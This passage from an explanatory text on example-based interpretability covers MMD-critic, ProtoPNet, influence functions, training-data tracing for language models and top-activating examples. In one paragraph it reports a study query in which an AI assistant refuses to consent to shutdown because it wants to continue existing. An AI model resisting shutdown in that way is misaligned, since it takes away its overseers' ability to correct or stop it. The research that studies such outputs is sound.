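MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity within the data, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second lowers the total when prototypes resemble many cases, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble each other. MMD-critic selects prototypes to make the total small. Comparing every possible set would take far too long, so it uses *greedy selection*, repeatedly adding the case that lowers MMD² the most until it has the chosen number of prototypes.

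Take the three clusters again, and suppose that similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The first term is (9² + 7² + 4²)/20² = 0.365. With a single prototype, MMD² is 0.465 if it comes from the cluster of 9, 0.665 if it comes from the 7 and 0.965 if it comes from the 4, so the first choice is a case from the 9. The candidates for second place then compare as follows:

| Second prototype from | First term | Second term | Third term | MMD² |
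|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 9 | 0.365 | −0.90 | 1.0 | 0.465 |
| Cluster of 7 | 0.365 | −0.80 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| Cluster of 4 | 0.365 | −0.65 | 0.5 | 0.215 |

The method chooses the case from the cluster of 7 as the second prototype. Another case from the cluster of 9 would have resembled more of the data, but the third term penalises it for duplicating the first prototype.

Greedy selection finds the best pair here, though it can miss the best set in general. Kim and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it achieves at least 63% of the best possible score, where the score is the first term minus MMD². One condition is that adding a prototype never lowers the score. The three clusters violate it, since an empty set scores 0 and a single prototype from the 9 scores −0.1. According to a presentation about the paper by Jitkrittum (2017), if each case has similarity 1 to itself,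 the proof requires a kernel that gives any two different cases a similarity of at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), which is about 0.0001 for 20 cases. The guarantee is of little practical use, because a dataset in which no case resembles any other has nothing to summarise.

MMD-critic finds criticisms with the *witness function*, which compares how similar a case is, on average, to the data and to the prototypes:

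w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

A positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the region around x, and a negative value means that they overrepresent it. In the example, the values are

- cluster of 9: 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05
- cluster of 7: 7/20 − 1/2 = −0.15
- cluster of 4: 4/20 − 0 = +0.20

MMD-critic selects the cases with the largest absolute values, so the criticism comes from the cluster of 4, which the prototypes left out.

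A budget of two criticisms gives an odder result, because the second comes from the cluster of 7, which already has a prototype. The remaining cases in the cluster of 4 also have a value of 0.20, but MMD-critic adds a term that rewards variety, log det K, where K is the table of similarities among the criticisms. For two cases from the same cluster, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, which rules the pair out. The method therefore selects a case from the cluster of 7, where the value is −0.15. The value is negative because that cluster is overrepresented, with 35% of the data but half of the prototypes. A viewer who has learnt that criticisms are what the prototypes miss would misread this one, because the display doesn't show that its value is negative.

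This happens because MMD-critic counts all prototypes equally. Three prototypes, one from each cluster, would each stand for a third of the data, and the largest absolute witness value would again be in the cluster of 4, this time negative. ProtoDash, from Gurumoorthy et al. (2017), learns a weight for each prototype. With one prototype per cluster, the weights would be 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, which match the data exactly. Its criticisms are the prototypes with the lowest weights. This changes the meaning of "criticism", since the case from the cluster of 4 is rare but well represented.

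One of the reviewers for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, objected that the second half of MMD-critic seemed to be a method for finding outliers, and that Kim and colleagues had not compared it with existing ones. The objection is only partly right about the mathematics. If one isolated case is added to the 20 and the two prototypes stay the same, its witness value is 1/21, or about 0.05, compared with 4/21, or about 0.19, for each case in the cluster of 4, so an isolated case counts for less than a neglected group. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the witness function, likewise concludes that it measures a coherent difference between two distributions, which is different from how improbable a single case is. In practice the two can coincide. Kim and colleagues wrote that their criticisms of handwritten digits clearly captured outliers, and the missing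 comparison would have shown how often simpler methods find the same cases.

### A pilot study with four participants

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the selected cases help people learn categories. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and computed similarity using an existing image network that represents each photograph as 2,048 numbers. The criticisms for one dog breed included a black-and-white picture and dogs in motion, and those for another included dogs in costumes.

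In the pilot study, each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants had to choose which group a new photograph belonged to. Four men each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. They worked under four conditions. Three used the same number of images, and the fourth used 100 images of each kind of animal.

| What participants saw | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
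|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Randomly sampled images | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| 100 images of each kind | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

Well-chosen cases had a large advantage over random ones, but with four participants even that is only a promising sign. The criticisms added 12.5 points, which is small compared with the spread, and participants answered more slowly with them. Another reviewer noted that people might have done equally well with prototypes and randomly chosen criticisms, which the study didn't test. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

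They defined a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Participants predicted ImageNet's own categories, and the study used no classifier, so it did not test forward simulation, although the definition resembles it. A participant who scored 100% would have learnt to recognise kit foxes, but the score would not show that they could predict how any particular network would classify a photograph of one.

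### Does the sky matter to the classifier?

The formulas for MMD² and the witness function contain cases and a kernel, but no classifier output. If the kernel compares pixels, every classifier trained on the dataset gets the same prototypes and criticisms, however differently the classifiers work. One version of MMD-critic treats cases from different classes as having nothing in common, but the classes are human labels, so it still doesn't use a classifier. A talk about the method by Kim and colleagues opens with the question "What's the data like?" and lists using the method to evaluate models as future work. Poché and colleagues note that most methods for selecting prototypes don't use the model and give an overview of the dataset.

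It is easy to confuse a claim about the data with a claim about the model. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, ran MMD-critic on CIFAR, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among the criticisms for the aeroplane class they saw many planes on a white background, and the caption concludes that "the sky background is important for the plane". The main text concludes only that most planes in CIFAR are in the sky and are shaped like passenger aircraft. But the caption appears in a chapter about explaining image classifiers, for which they had trained a network on CIFAR, so a reader could easily take it to mean that this network relies on the sky.

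The pictures don't fully support even the careful version of the claim, because they don't show how common each kind of image is. Two equally weighted prototypes make clusters of 9 and 7 look equally common, and a criticism may represent one odd image or a fifth of the data. To find out whether most planes are in the sky, someone would have to label the backgrounds and count them.

The claim about the network needs a different kind of evidence. Two classifiers could have the same accuracy on CIFAR even if one recognises aeroplanes by a blue upper half and the other by their wings. MMD-critic would select the same prototypes and criticisms for both, so these images can't show which classifier someone has. They can still suggest the hypothesis that a network relies on the sky, because a network trained on data where planes and sky occur together could learn that shortcut.

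An easy first test is to run the classifier on the selected cases, which Poché and colleagues describe as a way to find a model's weaknesses. Suppose it recognises all the prototypes but misses most of the planes on white backgrounds. This reveals a weakness in the model, but doesn't show that the background causes it. Bodria and colleagues noticed that some criticisms also had unusual shapes, so the shape might have caused the errors.

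To isolate the effect of the background, an experimenter could cut out a few hundred planes, paste each onto a white field and onto a different patch of sky, and compare the network's aeroplane scores. The new sky is a control, since the pasting itself might affect the scores. If the scores fall sharply on white but hardly change on the new sky, the background affects this network's scores. Pasting sky behind ships and trucks would show whether it raises their aeroplane scores too.

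The selection can also depend on the model. The simplest way is to group images by the class that the model *predicts*, so that the prototypes represent whatever it classifies as an aeroplane. If the classifier is accurate, however, these groups and their prototypes are almost the same as those based on the labels. The informative images are the few whose predicted class differs from their label.

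A developer can also compute the kernel from the model's own representation. The clusters then depend on which inputs the model represents as similar. As with neighbours, the difficulty is that a representation may contain information that doesn't affect the output. In the pilot study, dogs in costumes counted as criticisms partly because of how one image network represents dogs, even though nobody was trying to explain that network. Jitkrittum listed the influence of these representations as an open question.

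*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) selected prototypes of each class with MMD-critic, a general selection method. It then measured how close counterfactual images made by people and by programs came to those prototypes, using the cosine of gradients, the measure that Hanawa and colleagues recommended. The comparison depends on the model because the gradients are taken from it.

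Other work uses the witness function to criticise a model directly. In 2015, Lloyd and Ghahramani applied the MMD, which researchers already used to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, to checking statistical models that can generate data. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) describes how an analyst compares the observed data with data generated by the model, and the witness function is largest in absolute value where the two differ most. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) suggests the same for networks that generate images. A peak in these comparisons is evidence about the model, because the model produced one of the two collections. In MMD-critic, both collections come from the dataset, so a peak is evidence about the prototypes.

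### Networks that classify with prototypes

A designer can avoid the problem by building prototypes into the classifier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, did this with the *prototypical part network*, or ProtoPNet, which they demonstrated on photographs of 200 bird species. Each prototype stands for a small part of a training image, such as a sparrow's head. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

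1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, each representing one patch.
2. The network measures the distance between every patch and every prototype. There are 10 prototypes per species, so 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length as a patch's.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, and keeps the highest score that each prototype reaches anywhere in the photograph.
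4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up, which gives a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity between a patch z and a prototype p is

s(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. In an example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and any other species. With those weights, the two heads together add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23 to the total for the clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the total for Brewer's sparrow.

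Training penalises wrong classifications. It also pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage a prototype is a vector that may not correspond to any image. A projection step, unrelated to the plots called projections, then replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. This lets developers display the prototype as a piece of a real photograph, beside a heat map showing where the new photograph resembles it. A final training step adjusts the weights.

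Chen and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks of the same type. They stressed that their explanations are not post hoc, because the similarities shown to the viewer are the ones that produce the prediction. ProtoPNet is like a nearest-neighbour classifier in that respect, and a display of prototypes with their scores and weights shows the model itself. But the similarities depend on distances between vectors computed by a convolutional network with millions of parameters. A viewer sees only two image patches of birds and has to guess which shared features made their vectors close.

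### When similar patches do not look similar

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that the explanation works only if ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions on the bird photographs, using three ProtoPNets built on different standard networks.

In the first experiment they took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a head matched the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes, each at most 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range), that would move the match to another place. The changes were invisible to the eye, but the network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. It still identified the right species in every altered photograph, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that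 the matches behind it make sense.

Someone had to craft this noise, so the experiment shows that such mismatches can exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, closer to real use, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 species and applied strong JPEG compression to their training images, which left faint marks that people barely notice. They then tested the trained networks on compressed photographs of these species, followed by the clean originals. In the examples they show, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply for the clean version, though the two versions look alike. Accuracy fell too, which suggests that the networks had learnt to use the compression marks to recognise species.

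The display doesn't show this. A viewer sees a wing beside a similar wing and concludes that the network recognised the wing's pattern. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the network did use the score, but the viewer is wrong about what the score measures. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this a minor problem for birds, where people can easily see when a match is absurd, and a more serious one for medical images. If a hospital with many cancer patients stored its scans in a compressed format, a ProtoPNet could match two spots partly because of the compression, and few people looking at the spots could tell.

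The experimenters judged for themselves which patches looked alike and had no other participants. A later user study, HIVE, showed the explanations of prototype networks to other people. Hoffmann and colleagues presented their paper as a call for caution and did not dispute that such explanations are generally useful. They found that training on altered images, including deliberately disruptive ones, made ProtoPNets more robust but less accurate. ProtoTree, a later design, arranges prototypes in a decision tree, which makes the order of the comparisons easier to follow. It still relies on the same kind of similarity score, so a clearer structure alone would not solve the problem.

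A more direct remedy is to explain the similarity itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (Nauta et al., 2020) introduced a method for this before Hoffmann and colleagues published their criticism. The method alters one characteristic of a photograph at a time, such as its hue or the shapes in it, and measures how much the prototype's score changes. If the score for a red, round object stays high when the colour changes but drops when the shape changes, the network was responding to the shape. The two patches alone don't show which characteristics matter. This method does, but only for the characteristics that someone thought to alter. Altering hue and shape would not have revealed the effect of the compression marks, but comparing the scores for each photograph at several levels of compression would have.

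## Influential training examples: which cases shaped the prediction

An *influential example* is a training case whose removal would noticeably change the model or one of its predictions. Poché and colleagues illustrate this as a case that bends the decision boundary, whereas a neighbour only lies close to the query. Altering a photograph's hue or shape shows only what a finished network responds to, so finding influential examples requires working out what the network would have learnt without them.

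### Similar to the query, or responsible for the prediction

A training example can be similar to the query without being responsible for the prediction. Suppose a training set contains fifty almost identical images of zeros, and the query looks just like them. Its nearest neighbour is one of the fifty, but a network trained without that image would still have the other 49 and would almost certainly give the same answer.

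Training examples that are unlike the image being classified can also influence the prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, studied an image network that told dogs from fish, using 900 training photographs of each. Some of the photographs that most helped it recognise one particular fish were of dogs, which the network represented as very different from that fish. A dog photograph can help because it affects where the boundary between the classes lies. A second classifier, which compared pixels, also identified the fish correctly, but the photographs that influenced it mostly had pixels similar to those of the fish photograph.

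Koh and Liang also tested whether they could trace a fault they had planted in the training data. Their model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it was trained on about 20,000 patients. Three of the 24 young children in the original data had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the new model misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Three of them had pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth had pushed it away. The model's coefficients did not point to the children, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

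### Removing one case

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on case z when the model's parameters are θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training cases. Retraining without z gives new parameters θ̂₋z. The *leave-one-out influence* of z on a query q is

L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂)

If this score is positive, removing z raises the query's loss, so z was helpful. If it is negative, z was harmful. When the goal is to explain a prediction, the loss again uses the model's own answer as the label, as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020). Removing a case with a positive score should then make the model less confident in that answer. For the misread 6, the helpful cases would be the ones that supported the mistake.

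Ranking every training case this way requires one retraining per case, or 55,000 for the version of MNIST that Koh and Liang used. They avoided this with the *influence function*, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Instead of deleting z, it changes the weight of z by a small amount ε:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n removes z. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Let Δ be the resulting change in the parameters. If ε is small, a straight-line approximation to the gradient gives

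0 ≈ ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + HΔ, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Substituting −1/n for ε and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query's loss when z is absent:

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training case. It is close to zero if the model already fits that case well.
- H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. The inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to changes that cost the other cases little.
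- ∇L(q, θ̂) measures how the query's loss responds to a change in the parameters, and the ᵀ means that the vectors are combined as in a dot product.
- 1/n is the weight of a single case in the average.

The Hessian has one entry for each pair of parameters. Koh and Liang's simplest digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. Larger networks have larger Hessians, so programs have to approximate H⁻¹.

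### The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10

Estimating a mean is one of the simplest examples. The model has one parameter θ, and the loss on case z is ½(z − θ)². For the cases 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4, where the gradient for case z is 4 − z and the Hessian is 1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing z changes the estimate by (4 − z)/4.

| Case removed | New mean | Actual change | Predicted change |
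|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

Each predicted change is three quarters of the actual change because the formula uses the curvature for all four cases, although only three remain after one is removed. With n cases the ratio is (n − 1)/n, so this error nearly disappears in a large dataset. Even with four cases, the formula ranks them correctly.

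The estimated effect on a query can be much further off. For a query at 3, the loss is ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5 with all four cases and ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5 without the 10, so removing the 10 doesn't change the loss. The formula predicts a change of ¼ × (4 − 3) × (4 − 10) = −1.5, which would make the loss negative. It extrapolates from the slope at θ = 4, as if the loss kept falling at that rate, but the loss reaches 0 at θ = 3 and rises again as θ moves on to 2.

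The table also shows why unusual cases dominate rankings of influence. The 3 is closest to the estimate and has the least influence, and the 10 has the most. Logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, behaves similarly because the gradient for a training case is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives one case's label a probability of 99.9% and another's only 10%, the wrong-label probabilities are 0.001 and 0.9, so the second case has 900 times the influence if the two are otherwise alike.

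Mislabelled and ambiguous cases therefore tend to rank high, which is useful for cleaning data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails and simulated an inspector who checked the most influential emails first. This repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or in order of their loss. The same tendency is a weakness when explaining predictions, because the same few cases match many unrelated queries, as Hanawa and colleagues objected. These cases may resemble the criticisms that MMD-critic selects, but influence methods select them for their estimated effect on the model.

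### Following the steps of training

TracIn, a gradient-tracing method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses copies of the parameters saved during training. A training step on case z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, and this lowers the query's loss by about η∇L(q, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ). TracIn sums these amounts over the saved copies and needs no Hessian. It estimates how much the steps on z helped in the actual training run, whereas an influence function estimates what would change if z had less weight. TRAK, a 2023 method from Park and colleagues, compresses the gradients with a random matrix and treats the network as a linear model of the compressed gradients, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. It then averages the results over several networks, each trained on a different random part of the data, to reduce the effect of random variation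 between training runs.

### What the estimates match in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is usually true of a neural network. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a small network with about 2,600 parameters by removing the 100 cases with the most estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

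*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that influence estimates matched retraining less well in larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 with a small network and 0.24 with ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But retraining was an unreliable standard there too. Two more passes of training on all the images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

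In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the mismatch to three differences between retraining and the influence formula. First, retraining usually starts from the initial parameters and may reach a different solution that is just as good, while an influence function describes a small move away from the trained parameters. Second, programs add a *damping* term to make the Hessian invertible, which keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters. Third, if the original training stopped early, the retrained model may differ partly because it trained for longer.

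They then defined a quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It describes what happens when someone raises the trained network's loss on case z while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. The table gives correlations between influence estimates and the change in test loss on MNIST under each definition of removal.

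| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not inherently fragile, but that they accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining the model without a case. These estimates may be good enough for finding mislabelled data, but they are much less help to someone who wants to know whether the model would have made the same prediction if it had never seen that case.

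The low correlations with retraining may also exaggerate the problem, because Bae and colleagues removed cases at random, and most single cases have effects so small that chance variation can hide them. Basu and colleagues mostly tested the highest-ranked cases, and the correlations dropped considerably when they tried lower-ranked ones in a small network. The top of a list is therefore more trustworthy than the middle, at least in small networks.

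### What kind of text influences a language model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. For each query, which consisted of a prompt and a completion, they estimated how much each training passage raised or lowered the probability of the completion.

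In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One passage with wording like "continue existing" was about coalition politics in Israel, and another was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave behind Hal, the ship's computer. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the query but had a common theme of survival and farewell.

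Grosse and colleagues found a similar shift from shared wording to shared themes in other queries. They also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the completion "Paris", a sentence that mentions Paris before France would therefore have little influence, even if it states the same fact.

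No single training passage explained a completion by itself. On the study's scale, an influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the completion's probability by e, or about 2.7. None of the eight queries plotted for the largest model had a passage above 1, and values above 0.1, which means an increase in probability of about 10%, were rare. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query.

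These results are estimates that Grosse and colleagues checked against the PBRF rather than against retraining. They searched only part of the training text and studied models before the *fine-tuning* that turns them into assistants. The lists they printed may also look more sensible than the full rankings, because they usually left out passages whose influence came from just a few tokens. Those passages often seemed irrelevant, but the researchers acknowledged that they didn't know whether they were errors or real influences.

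### Checking the lists against known causes

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring text is related to what the model learnt. They trained one language model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", the removed sentences had probably made the difference. The researchers then ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction.

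The best results ranged from 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives, where a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as a country's capital, scores were at most 35% with one collection of training text and 26% with Wikipedia. A plain TracIn-style comparison of gradients was the weakest method overall.

A sentence without the construction may still be a valid result. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy". With facts, 66% of the top sentences from the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Many sentences about Paris may well make "Paris" a likelier answer to questions about capitals. But a reader looking for the sentence that taught the model the fact usually won't find it. The experimenters trained each model only once, and the models were small by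 current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

Sindlinger and colleagues also cite research that casts doubt on leave-one-out influence. The result of removing one case depends heavily on randomness in retraining and can miss the effect of a group, as with the fifty zeros. Different attribution methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim.

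### Finding the same words in the training data

OLMoTrace searches for matching text and doesn't estimate influence at all. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo language models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
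2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23.
3. For each stretch it retrieves up to ten documents, picking them at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and answer.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found documents containing the same words, often with a link to the original web page. A reader can open the page and judge whether to believe it. But Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

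A matching document can have almost no influence. If a phrase occurs in 10,000 documents, OLMoTrace shows ten of them, and deleting those ten would leave 9,990 others with the same phrase. Text can also be influential without matching, like the passage about Hal. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching partly because they assumed that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential, but the results from Grosse and colleagues suggest that this holds less well for larger models. The search can also miss copied text that has been slightly changed. In a test with code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

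### What a reader can conclude from a list of influential documents

A chatbot might list five "most influential documents" below its answer to a question about a medicine. If the list comes from exact matching, the reader can conclude that the matched words appeared in the training data. If it comes from an influence function, the reader has an estimate that giving these documents slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

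Neither list shows that the answer is true, since false documents can also be influential, or that the model would have answered differently without the five documents. The lists also don't show that the model looked up these documents when answering. Readers can easily assume it did, because some chatbots do search for documents before answering, use them as input, and list them in much the same way.

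The reader also cannot check the list by seeing whether the documents look relevant. The photographs of dogs looked irrelevant to the fish but had helped the network recognise it, and a document on the right subject may have had no measurable effect. This matters most when people use such lists to assign blame or payment. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could make either unfair. Retraining the model without the suspected documents would give better evidence, but this takes a lot of computing even for research models. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors.

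A display could at least show the size of each estimated effect. In the hospital data, readers would see four children with scores far above everyone else's and have good reason to look at them first. Below the medicine answer, they might see five documents that each raise the answer's probability by a few per cent, followed by thousands with scores almost as high.

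## Top-activating examples: reading an internal unit from the inputs that excite it

Influence estimates link a prediction to training data, but they don't show what happens inside the model. To look inside, researchers often pick one internal *unit*, find the inputs that activate it most strongly, called its *top-activating examples*, and look for what those inputs have in common. If a unit's top ten examples are all sentences about cooking, a researcher might call it a cooking unit. The name could be right, but ten sentences are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

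### Neurons, directions and features

Researchers apply the method to several kinds of unit:

- A *neuron* is one entry in a layer's representation, and its *activation* on an input is the value of that entry.
- A *direction* combines all the entries. Its activation is the dot product ⟨h(x), v⟩ of the representation with a fixed vector v. If v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, the result is the activation of a single neuron.
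- A *sparse-autoencoder feature* is a direction that a second network has learnt from the representations of the first.

The reason for the second network is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. On one hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and keeping only a few active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these directions by rewriting each representation h as

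h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where the directions d stay the same for every input and the activations z, which are never negative, are mostly zero. (Most versions also add a constant vector.) Training commonly minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m), where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty on activity. Suppose that the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and that h = (3, 4). The first two directions reproduce h with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third reproduces it alone with an activation of 5, so the penalty favours the solution with one active feature. Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some with 73,728 features for representations of 2,304 numbers.

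Labelling a unit takes four steps:

1. A program runs a large collection of texts or images through the model and records the unit's activation on each.
2. It sorts the inputs by activation and keeps the top ten or so.
3. It marks where the unit responded, such as a word in a sentence. For images, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes hiding the inactive patches or overlaying a heat map.
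4. A person or a language model names what the marked parts share.

*DECODE* (2026) gives two examples of features that are easy to label. One responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and the other responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests misspellings. People can't label tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models now write most of the labels.

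### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Before 2020, many researchers preferred to show *feature visualisations*, synthetic images made by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared these with ordinary photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The units they studied were feature maps, groups of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image, from the image classifier GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1.

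In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. They chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the natural images. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

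A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the images shown. Participants who saw only one strongly activating image scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. With nine images from each extreme of activation, the scores were 91% and 72%. People familiar with this type of network did no better than lay participants, which is encouraging for non-specialists, although the task only required matching pictures. The task resembles forward simulation, but participants predicted one unit's activation rather than the network's classification.

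Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing new photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with nine vision models, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowd workers. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. People scored about 80% with natural images, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

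They also made the task harder for two of the models. The reference images stayed at the extremes, but the new photographs now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, where it was already near chance with synthetic references, and kept falling at the lower percentiles. People had learnt what the most extreme images looked like, but this helped them surprisingly little with the rest. The 99th percentile is still a strong response, since only 10,000 photographs in a million would activate the unit more. The activations also showed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, which is evidence against a unit's few strongest responses being a separate group with a different cause. Such a group might have made the test unfair to the method.

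### From shared property to use

A researcher who reads a unit from its top examples usually reasons like this:

1. The top examples share a property P.
2. Therefore, the unit detects P.
3. Therefore, the model uses P.

Each line is a stronger claim than the one before it. Ten sentences about cooking can establish the first. For the unit to *detect* cooking, it must respond to cooking in general and not to other topics. For the model to *use* cooking, this response must also affect the model's output, which it might not.

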